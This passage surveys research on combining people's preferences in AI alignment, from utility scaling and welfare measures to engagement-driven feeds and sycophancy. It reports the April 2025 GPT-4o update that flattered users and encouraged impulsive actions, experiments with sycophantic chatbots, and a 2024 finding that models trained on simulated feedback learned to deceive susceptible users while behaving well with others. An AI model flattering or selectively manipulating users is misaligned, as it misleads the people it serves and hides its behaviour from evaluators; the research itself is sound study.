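People can also exploit this. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that when a system is trained on anonymous comparisons and utilities are linear, annotators always gain by answering as if their preferences were stronger than they are, and always gain more by exaggerating further. If everyone chose without errors, nobody could gain this way, but the choices would contain no information about how strong their preferences are.

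### Giving everyone the same range or total

A developer can limit exaggeration by scaling each person's utilities so that their worst option is worth 0 and their best is worth 1. With only two answers, this amounts to a majority vote, which answer 2 wins in the 90/10 example. Adding a third answer worth −10 to everybody reverses the result, even though nobody would choose that answer. The majority's preference for answer 2 shrinks to 0.5/11, or about 0.05, while the minority's preference for answer 1 is still worth 1, so answer 1 wins.

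Researchers often make each person's utilities add up to 1 when they calculate worst-case bounds, but this has the same weakness. It can also reverse the result you would get by putting everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose one person likes only answer X, and three others each like five answers equally, including Y but not X. On the 0 to 1 scale, X gets a total of 1 and Y gets 3. If each person's utilities add up to 1, the three each give Y only 0.2, so X wins by 1 to 0.6. Making utilities add up to 1 gives people less influence over any one answer if they would be happy with many.

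Both methods can be defended as giving everyone an equal say. Neither allows one person to have more at stake overall than another. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026), a paper in economic theory, finds that the most widely studied ways of combining people's preferences between gambles all add up utilities in some common unit, and differ only in which unit they use. When each person's utilities are scaled from 0 to 1, for example, the unit is in effect the gap between that person's worst and best options.

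### Measuring utility in money

A developer could use money as the common unit by asking how much people would pay to get one answer instead of another. This would usually give richer people more weight, because a dollar matters less to someone who has many. Suppose members of the minority would pay $1 per unit of utility, and the richer majority would pay $10. Averaged over the whole population, the minority would pay $1.05 per person to avoid answer 2 and the majority would pay $4.50 per person to get it, so answer 2 wins. Answer 2 would win whenever the majority paid more than 2.3 times as much per unit as the minority. PRISM-X, the study of personalised chatbots, has a similar problem when it averages hypothetical prices, because its participants live in 52 countries.

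Economists have a more careful method, which measures someone's welfare as the income they would need, at a fixed set of reference prices, to be as well off as they are now. *Identifying the Distribution of Welfare from Discrete Choice* (Capéau, De Sadeleer and Maes, 2025) shows how to recover the distribution of this measure from one choice per person, without assuming an error distribution or knowing how preferences vary.

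Suppose people with an income of $1,000 can use a free chatbot or pay $20 for a better one, and the reference price of the better one is $50. Someone who pays has $980 left. Their welfare is at least $1,010 if they like having the better chatbot and $980 at least as much as having the free one and $1,010. People with an income of $1,010 face that choice when the better chatbot costs $30. If 40% of them buy it, then 40% of the population would have a welfare of at least $1,010 with the better chatbot at $20. Repeating this at other prices and incomes gives the whole distribution of welfare.

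The method requires enough variation in prices and incomes, and assumes that people's preferences are independent of both. Capéau and colleagues call this assumption strong but standard. To find out whether a price change mostly benefits people who were already well off, researchers need to observe the same people before and after it. Otherwise, they can only give a range of possible results.

The choice of reference prices also affects who counts as worse off. Suppose the better chatbot is worth $40 to Ann, who buys it and has $980 left. It is worth $5 to Ben, who uses the free one and keeps his $1,000. With a reference price of $50, Ann's welfare is $1,020 and Ben's is $1,000, so Ben is worse off. With a reference price of zero, Ann's welfare is $980 and Ben's is $995, so Ann is worse off. Capéau and colleagues leave this choice to researchers' ethical judgement. *Interpersonally Comparable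 Utility* concludes that adding up such amounts requires a separate value judgement, because amounts calculated at the same reference prices may still not be in a common unit of utility.

A developer could give an extra dollar less weight when it goes to someone who is already well off, but would have to decide how much less. Measuring utility in dollars also requires data on choices that involve prices, and comparisons of two chatbot answers don't involve prices.

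### Ranking policies without comparing people

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids comparing people's utilities by using each person's ranking of policies instead. It considers an AI system that acts in an environment shared by several people with different reward functions. Each policy is represented as a point whose coordinates give how often the policy takes each action in each situation. A policy's rank for a person is the share of the space's volume made up of policies that the person likes less. Changing the zero point or unit of someone's rewards doesn't affect these ranks.

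If the system only has to choose between answers 1 and 2, the space is a line running from always giving answer 1 to always giving answer 2. Different ways of combining people's ranks then give different policies for the 90/10 population:

| Rule | Share of answer 2 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Borda: add up everyone's ranks | 100% | −0.1 |
| Quantile fairness: make the lowest rank as high as possible | 50% | 0.2 |
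| Proportional veto: a group with x% of the people can veto x% of the policies | 90% | −0.04 |

Always giving answer 1 would achieve 0.5. None of the three rules would change its choice if answer 2 were worth −3 to the minority instead of −10, because ranks don't show how much is at stake. Quantile fairness also ignores how many people hold each preference, so the result would be 50% even if only one person objected to answer 2.

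Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that every person ranks above at least 1/e, or about 37%, of all possible policies. Suppose three people each object to a different one of three answers. If the model gives each answer a third of the time, each person prefers this policy to 44% of all possible mixtures of the answers, and no other mixture achieves as high a percentage for all three. With more people and more answers, the figure in examples like this falls towards 37%.

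Volumes depend on how the developer counts the options. If the developer counts a paraphrase of answer 2 as a third answer in the 90/10 example, the line becomes a triangle. Quantile fairness then gives answer 2 or its paraphrase 71% of the time instead of 50%.

Alamdari and colleagues simulated monitoring five warehouses when only one could be inspected at a time. People cared about different warehouses, and random factors made some people's penalties larger than others'. Maximising the sum achieved the highest total by almost ignoring one person. When each person cared about one warehouse, the Gini index, which is zero when everyone does equally well, was 0.44 for the sum, 0.29 for the minimum and 0.02 for quantile fairness.

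This supports quantile fairness if the size of the penalties is meaningless. If the size reflects real stakes, it may have been right that the sum favoured the people with the most to lose. The Gini index also requires comparing people, and Alamdari and colleagues calculated it after scaling each person's results from 0 to 1.

Some of the rules are hard to compute. For example, finding the policy that the most people rank first is NP-hard, even approximately. The simulation had 243 possible states and six actions, far fewer than a language model's possible conversations and replies.

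### Measuring a model's impact on each person

Wojtowicz and colleagues accept the need to weigh people against each other and try to show the consequences. With linear utilities, a model's algorithmic impact is the average amount of each feature it delivers when choosing between pairs of answers, compared with choosing at random.

In the earlier example, 60% of people value a unit of chattiness at 0.1 and the other 40% value it at −0.8. Suppose the answers in each pair differ only by one unit of chattiness, and the model picks the chattier one 80% of the time. That is 30 percentage points more than random choice, so the impact is 0.3 units of chattiness. Multiplying this by the value each person places on a unit gives the change in their welfare, a gain of 0.03 for the majority and a loss of 0.24 for the minority. The average change is −0.078.

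With many features, the impact is a list of such numbers, and each person's welfare is still a weighted sum of them. The achievable impacts form a convex set, so any mixture of two achievable impacts is also achievable. This makes it possible to find the best impact with standard linear optimisation and then work out which model parameters produce or approach it.

Besides weighting each person's welfare, designers can set a floor below which no one's welfare may fall. In the 90/10 example, the best policy on average is always to give answer 1, which leaves the majority 0.25 worse off than a coin toss between the answers. If the designer requires that no one be worse off than under a coin toss, only the coin toss is allowed, and average utility falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If the floor allows a loss of up to 0.1 relative to the coin toss, the model can give answer 1 in 70% of cases, for an average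 of 0.32. A floor increases the weight of the people it protects. Here, either floor has the same effect as raising the majority's total weight from 0.9 to 2.1.

A floor at the coin-toss level doesn't depend on anyone's unit of utility, because changing the unit can't turn a loss into a gain. Neither does a floor that limits each person's loss to a fraction of the most they could gain. Designers can also set floors for groups, allow a person to lose if others gain enough, or limit how much everyone else may lose to accommodate one person.

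Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model answers. Under both ordinary RLHF and the policy with the highest average welfare, some of the 2,387 annotators in the language model dataset, Community Alignment, did worse than they would have with random choices. A floor prevented losses beyond the chosen limit but lowered average welfare, mostly because protecting a small number of people greatly reduced everyone else's welfare.

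The researchers also compared the results with and without one person's data to measure how that person's participation affects everyone else. These estimates were unreliable for two of the datasets. When they split each person's comparisons in half and estimated the effects from each half, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.90 for kidney allocation, but only 0.39 for Community Alignment and 0.08 for the trolley problems. The assumption of linear utilities seems to matter less. Adding squared features changed which policy was best, but using the linear policy anyway lost at most 4% of the achievable welfare.

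The method doesn't solve the problem of units. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate each person's weights by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to that person's choices, so people who choose more consistently get larger weights. They report that preferences in the kidney and food datasets differ between people mostly in strength rather than direction. Some of that difference in strength could come from how consistently people chose.

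### Choosing the rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should deliberately choose a rule for combining people's preferences, because fitting one reward model to conflicting preferences combines them in a way that is hard to inspect. They propose adding an explicit step to RLHF for this. In one version, several people rank the same answers, and the developer combines their rankings with a stated voting rule before fitting the reward model. In another, a model predicts how each member of a representative sample would rate an answer, and the developer combines the ratings with a stated welfare function. The second version can reflect how strongly people feel, but only if the ratings are on a common scale.

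They expect an explicit choice to produce a fairer system that more people accept. Halpern and colleagues add that stating precisely what properties a rule should have exposes its value judgements and lets researchers compare it mathematically with other rules. Neither argument shows which rule is right, but people can at least object to a rule they know about.

A public rule may also be easier to manipulate. Conitzer and colleagues describe three people who rate an answer from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3 and expects the other two to rate it 6. An honest rating would make the average 5, but a rating of 0 lowers it to 4, closer to the 3 this person wants. Using the median removes the incentive, because it stays at 6 either way. But the median would also stay at 6 if this person gave a 0 because the answer would be a disaster for them.

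Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that weights and floors give power to whoever sets them, but reply that developers already exercise this power when they decide whose comparisons to collect. They leave open who should set the weights and floors.

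## Do choices and ratings track what is good for people?

A developer could read and combine people's preferences correctly and still serve them poorly, because what someone chooses or rates highly may not be good for them. Suppose the developer knows the exact utilities behind everyone's choices in the 90/10 example, including the minority's −10 for answer 2. The −10 measures how strongly the minority rejects the answer, not their reason for rejecting it. If answer 2 is an accurate health warning that they resent, reading it might benefit them, say by 3. Its average benefit would then be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, compared with 0.5 for answer 1, so a developer who followed people's preferences would choose the worse answer.

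People choose against their own interests for several reasons. They act on impulse, like a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips they meant to leave alone. They reward answers that repeat their false beliefs. They rate advice before they know how it turned out, and they enjoy hearing that they are right. Many people make the same mistakes, so these don't cancel out across people as random errors can, and collecting more feedback only makes the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

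### A quick self and a considered self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models how impulse affects someone scrolling through a feed of posts or videos. In the model, the person has a quick self and a considered self. After each item, the quick self moves on to the next one with probability p, before the person has thought about whether to stop. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to continue. The considered self gets a value v from each item while it is interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. With every item, the person also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the considered self's gains and losses as welfare.

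The considered self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average. The quick self then adds another p/(1 − p) items, which cost time and bring no benefit. If the person visits at all, the averages per visit are

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With v = 2 and W = 1, this gives:

| Content | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (q = 1/2, p = 0) | 2 | 2 |
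| Interesting for longer (q = 2/3, p = 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Harder to stop (q = 1/2, p = 1/2) | 3 | 1 |
| Harder still (q = 1/2, p = 2/3) | 4 | 0 |

A company that records only the length of visits can't tell the second row from the third. If it keeps making the content harder to stop, p eventually passes 2/3, the drawbacks of a visit outweigh its benefits, and the considered self stays away. The company sees use rise steadily and then suddenly drop to nothing.

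Content that is hard to stop can also be more enjoyable. Suppose each item is worth 2 + 2p. Welfare then rises from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1/2, but falls to 0 when p reaches about 0.84, where people view 7.4 items per visit. Engagement is a good guide to welfare only in the first part of that range, and the length of visits doesn't show where that part ends.

The company in this model cares only about its users' welfare, so the problem arises even without a conflict between their welfare and profit. The model assumes that the considered self correctly predicts how a visit will go. People who underestimate how long they will stay would keep coming back even when p is above 2/3, and their welfare would be negative.

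### What people engage with and what they say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared two feeds for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. One was Twitter's feed, which ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies and time spent looking. The other showed the latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the first ten tweets from each feed in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like these.

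Readers rated tweets from the engagement feed slightly higher overall than those from the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The engagement feed also contained more hostility towards readers' political opponents or allies (0.24 standard deviations), and its political tweets gave readers a worse opinion of the other side (0.17). Twitter's earlier experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement feed. The extra time was therefore poor evidence that people wanted the political tweets they saw, although engagement was still of some use as a signal for tweets in general.

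Milli and colleagues then ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's stated preferences and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement feed, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without adding more tweets from the reader's own side.

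This second comparison was exploratory, and about half of the available tweets came from the engagement feed. Nobody used the new feed, so the results show that it would contain different tweets but not whether it would make people's lives better.

### The GPT‑4o update

After OpenAI updated GPT‑4o in ChatGPT in April 2025, the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training and changed how it used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

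Before OpenAI launched an update to GPT‑4o, its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and went with the users' response. It completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In a post about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

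OpenAI's account makes it likely that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed, but it doesn't show how much, because the company changed several things at once and didn't publish their separate effects. It is clearer why the trial failed. OpenAI used users' approval to test a model it had partly trained on users' approval, so the test was likely to miss the same problem as the training.

### Whether people like flattery, and what it does to them

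Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments on advice about personal conflicts. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict in which users of the website Reddit had judged them to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a supportive or critical chatbot. The table shows how much the supportive version changed their answers on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with the critical one:

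| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, with the adviser described as a human or an AI (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

People who got supportive advice were also more willing to return to the same adviser. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who got supportive advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who got critical advice. Describing the adviser as an AI lowered participants' ratings of the advice but didn't reduce its influence.

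These experiments have no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Criticism may therefore have caused some of the differences, by making people more apologetic and less satisfied. In the live chats, nobody heard the other person's side, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions after one conversation, not whether the relationships got better or worse.

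In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that theirs gave the most useful advice. This makes it harder to call their choice a mistake, since feeling understood may be part of what they wanted from the conversation.

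More flattery doesn't always earn higher ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions and 198 people revise emails with one of four versions of the same model. One version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and the fourth was told neither. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions. The version told to prioritize accuracy scored 81.9%, the one without instructions 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%.

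Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But they didn't rate the sycophantic versions higher than the uninstructed one, which already agreed with users' stated opinions 71.7% of the time on one test. There was also no clear difference among the four versions in how often people changed their minds or how good their final emails were. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed moderate differences. Still, the results suggest that accuracy can lower users' approval even when extra flattery wouldn't raise it, and that a less satisfying assistant isn't necessarily more useful.

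### How training amplifies agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a small bias in people's feedback can become a large one in the trained model. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees in 30% of its answers and corrects the user in the rest. If annotators pick an agreeing answer over a correcting one 55% of the time, the reward model scores agreement higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.20/λ), where λ is the weight on the KL penalty. The share of agreeing answers rises from 30% to 34% if λ = 1, and to 76% if λ = 0.1.

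Scores usually vary among the agreeing answers and among the correcting ones. The general formula is

change in the share of agreeing answers = a(1 − a) × (M₁ − M₀) / M

Here a is the share of agreeing answers before training. M₁ is the average of e^(score/λ) over the agreeing answers, M₀ is the same average over the correcting answers, and M is the average over all answers. If a model almost never agrees with a false belief before training, a(1 − a) is close to zero, so there is little agreement to amplify.

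Whether training increases or reduces agreement can depend on how strongly the developer trains the model. Suppose nine tenths of the agreeing answers are as popular as before, but the rest endorse something so dangerous that annotators prefer them to a correction only 2% of the time. Agreeing answers then score 0.21 lower than corrections on average. Very light training (λ = 10) slightly reduces agreement, to 29.7%. Stronger training (λ = 0.1) raises it to 74%, because it favours the highest-scoring answers, which are the less dangerous agreeing ones.

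Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, selecting the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made agreement with the user's mistake more common, while on the others it made agreement less common.

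Annotators may favour agreement with the user because it seems kind or because they share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as happens when users rate answers with a thumbs up or down.

Marcus Williams and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models trained on simulated user feedback could learn to manipulate or deceive users to get better ratings. Some did this mainly with susceptible users and behaved well with everyone else, which makes the problem hard to detect in average results. Real users may react differently from simulated ones, but the experiments show that a model can learn such behaviour without anyone intending it.

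### Asking later and asking different questions

In the example with two selves, the company could distinguish good from bad ways of increasing engagement by asking some users afterwards which items they were glad to have seen. Users view three items on average in both cases, but the considered self values all three when content stays interesting for longer and only two when content is harder to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even small amounts of extra data could help companies understand what their content does to people.

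OpenAI announced a similar change after the GPT‑4o update, saying it would give long-term satisfaction a lot of weight, but this plan was untested. Delayed ratings help only if people find out what happened in the meantime. People who follow bad instructions for repairing a bicycle will soon notice, but if a chatbot tells them not to apologise to a friend, they may never learn that an apology would have saved the friendship.

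Return visits have the same weakness. Milli and colleagues mention a recommendation method that uses them to judge whether content matches people's considered preferences. But participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more willing to return after supportive advice, so a system that learned from return visits could also learn to flatter.

Surveys of wellbeing measure something closer to what the developer wants to know. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media didn't become less happy, and some became happier. But effects on life as a whole are hard to trace to a particular answer. If one version of a chatbot raised life satisfaction by 0.01 standard deviations, an experiment would need about 157,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A large company could compare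 two models this way, but it couldn't collect a separate measurement for every answer it uses in training. It would also face the problems with happiness scales that affect other ratings.

A developer can also choose evaluators who know more than the user. These evaluators can check the answer to a factual question before judging it. For a personal conflict, they might need to hear from both sides, which a developer can rarely arrange. Ordinary users can also provide better information if the developer asks about something other than satisfaction. In an experiment from *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated deliberately sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. People can evidently recognise strong flattery, but the chatbots were designed to differ, and milder flattery may be harder to notice.

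Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead. In the example with a score difference of 0.20, subtracting 0.20 from every agreeing answer would keep agreement at 30%. They prove that the right penalty prevents training from increasing agreement while changing the trained model as little as possible. Papadatos and Freedman had earlier found that penalising agreement reduces sycophancy, but nobody has shown that Shapira and colleagues' penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one. The developer also needs a reliable way to detect agreement and to know which beliefs are false. Even then, the penalty only stops the problem from getting worse, since the model still agrees with the mistake 30% of the time.

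### What welfare is

Whether these remedies correct a mistake or impose someone else's values depends partly on what welfare is. Suppose someone argues with a friend and asks a chatbot for advice. The chatbot tells them they did nothing wrong, so they feel better, never apologise and lose the friendship.

Some philosophers and economists hold that people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. This view fits the fact that people usually know their own lives better than a company does, and it doesn't require everyone to agree on what makes a good life. On this view, the flattering advice can still be harmful if the person cared more about the friendship than about feeling better. The view is harder to defend when someone's wishes rest on a mistake. If the person wants to avoid the friend only because they misunderstood a remark, getting what they want doesn't seem to help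 them.

A common response is to count only informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew the relevant facts and thought about them carefully. The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi defended a version of this view. After hearing the friend's side, the person in the example might want to apologise. But nobody can observe what someone would want with full information, so the developer has to guess. Becoming better informed might also change a person's tastes. After studying wine for years, someone might want an expensive bottle that they wouldn't enjoy now.

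Other philosophers treat preferences as evidence of welfare, and think things like friendship, health and knowledge are good for people whether or not they want them. Losing a friend is then a loss even if the person never regrets it. This view can explain what is wrong when people who have lived in poverty for a long time learn to want very little, a problem Amartya Sen emphasised. But someone has to decide which things count as good and how to weigh them against each other, and people disagree about both.

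In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences leave out much of what people value and why they value it. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on these standards. An assistant might then have to be honest about a user's mistake even if the user would rate flattery higher. This approach doesn't require a complete theory of welfare, but it needs a fair way to settle disagreements about the standards, which brings back the problem of how to weigh different people's interests.

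### The charge of paternalism

Critics can object that a company is paternalistic if it overrules people's choices for their own good. It may misunderstand what they need, or use their welfare as an excuse to serve its own interests. Naveed and Fain's results partly support this objection. If a company had given everyone the more accurate assistant, people would have been less satisfied with it, and the studies found no clear improvement in their emails to compensate.

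One answer is that following what people say they want on reflection also respects their choices. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted in AI. A developer who trains for accuracy despite lower ratings may therefore be giving people what they asked for. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly measure welfare by what people prefer on reflection. This answer works less well for things that are good for people but that they don't want even after careful thought, and the political tweets show that people's stated wishes can also be one-sided.

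A company also can't avoid influencing people's choices, because it has to decide which options to show them. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) shows that limiting the options can help people even when the system's preferences differ from theirs. In the paper's example, Alice chooses between three routes, and only the first has any value for her. One time in ten, she mistakes the second route for the best. If a map application shows her only the first and third, she always picks the first.

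The application would do harm if it hid the first route instead. Song and colleagues also find cases in which the system that maximises average welfare leaves some people no better off than if they had chosen alone. A developer can reduce this risk by letting people see the hidden options or turn the filter off. People could also decide in advance, after reflection, whether they want a chatbot to challenge them. But if they can change that setting at any time, they may impulsively switch it off after the first unwelcome answer.
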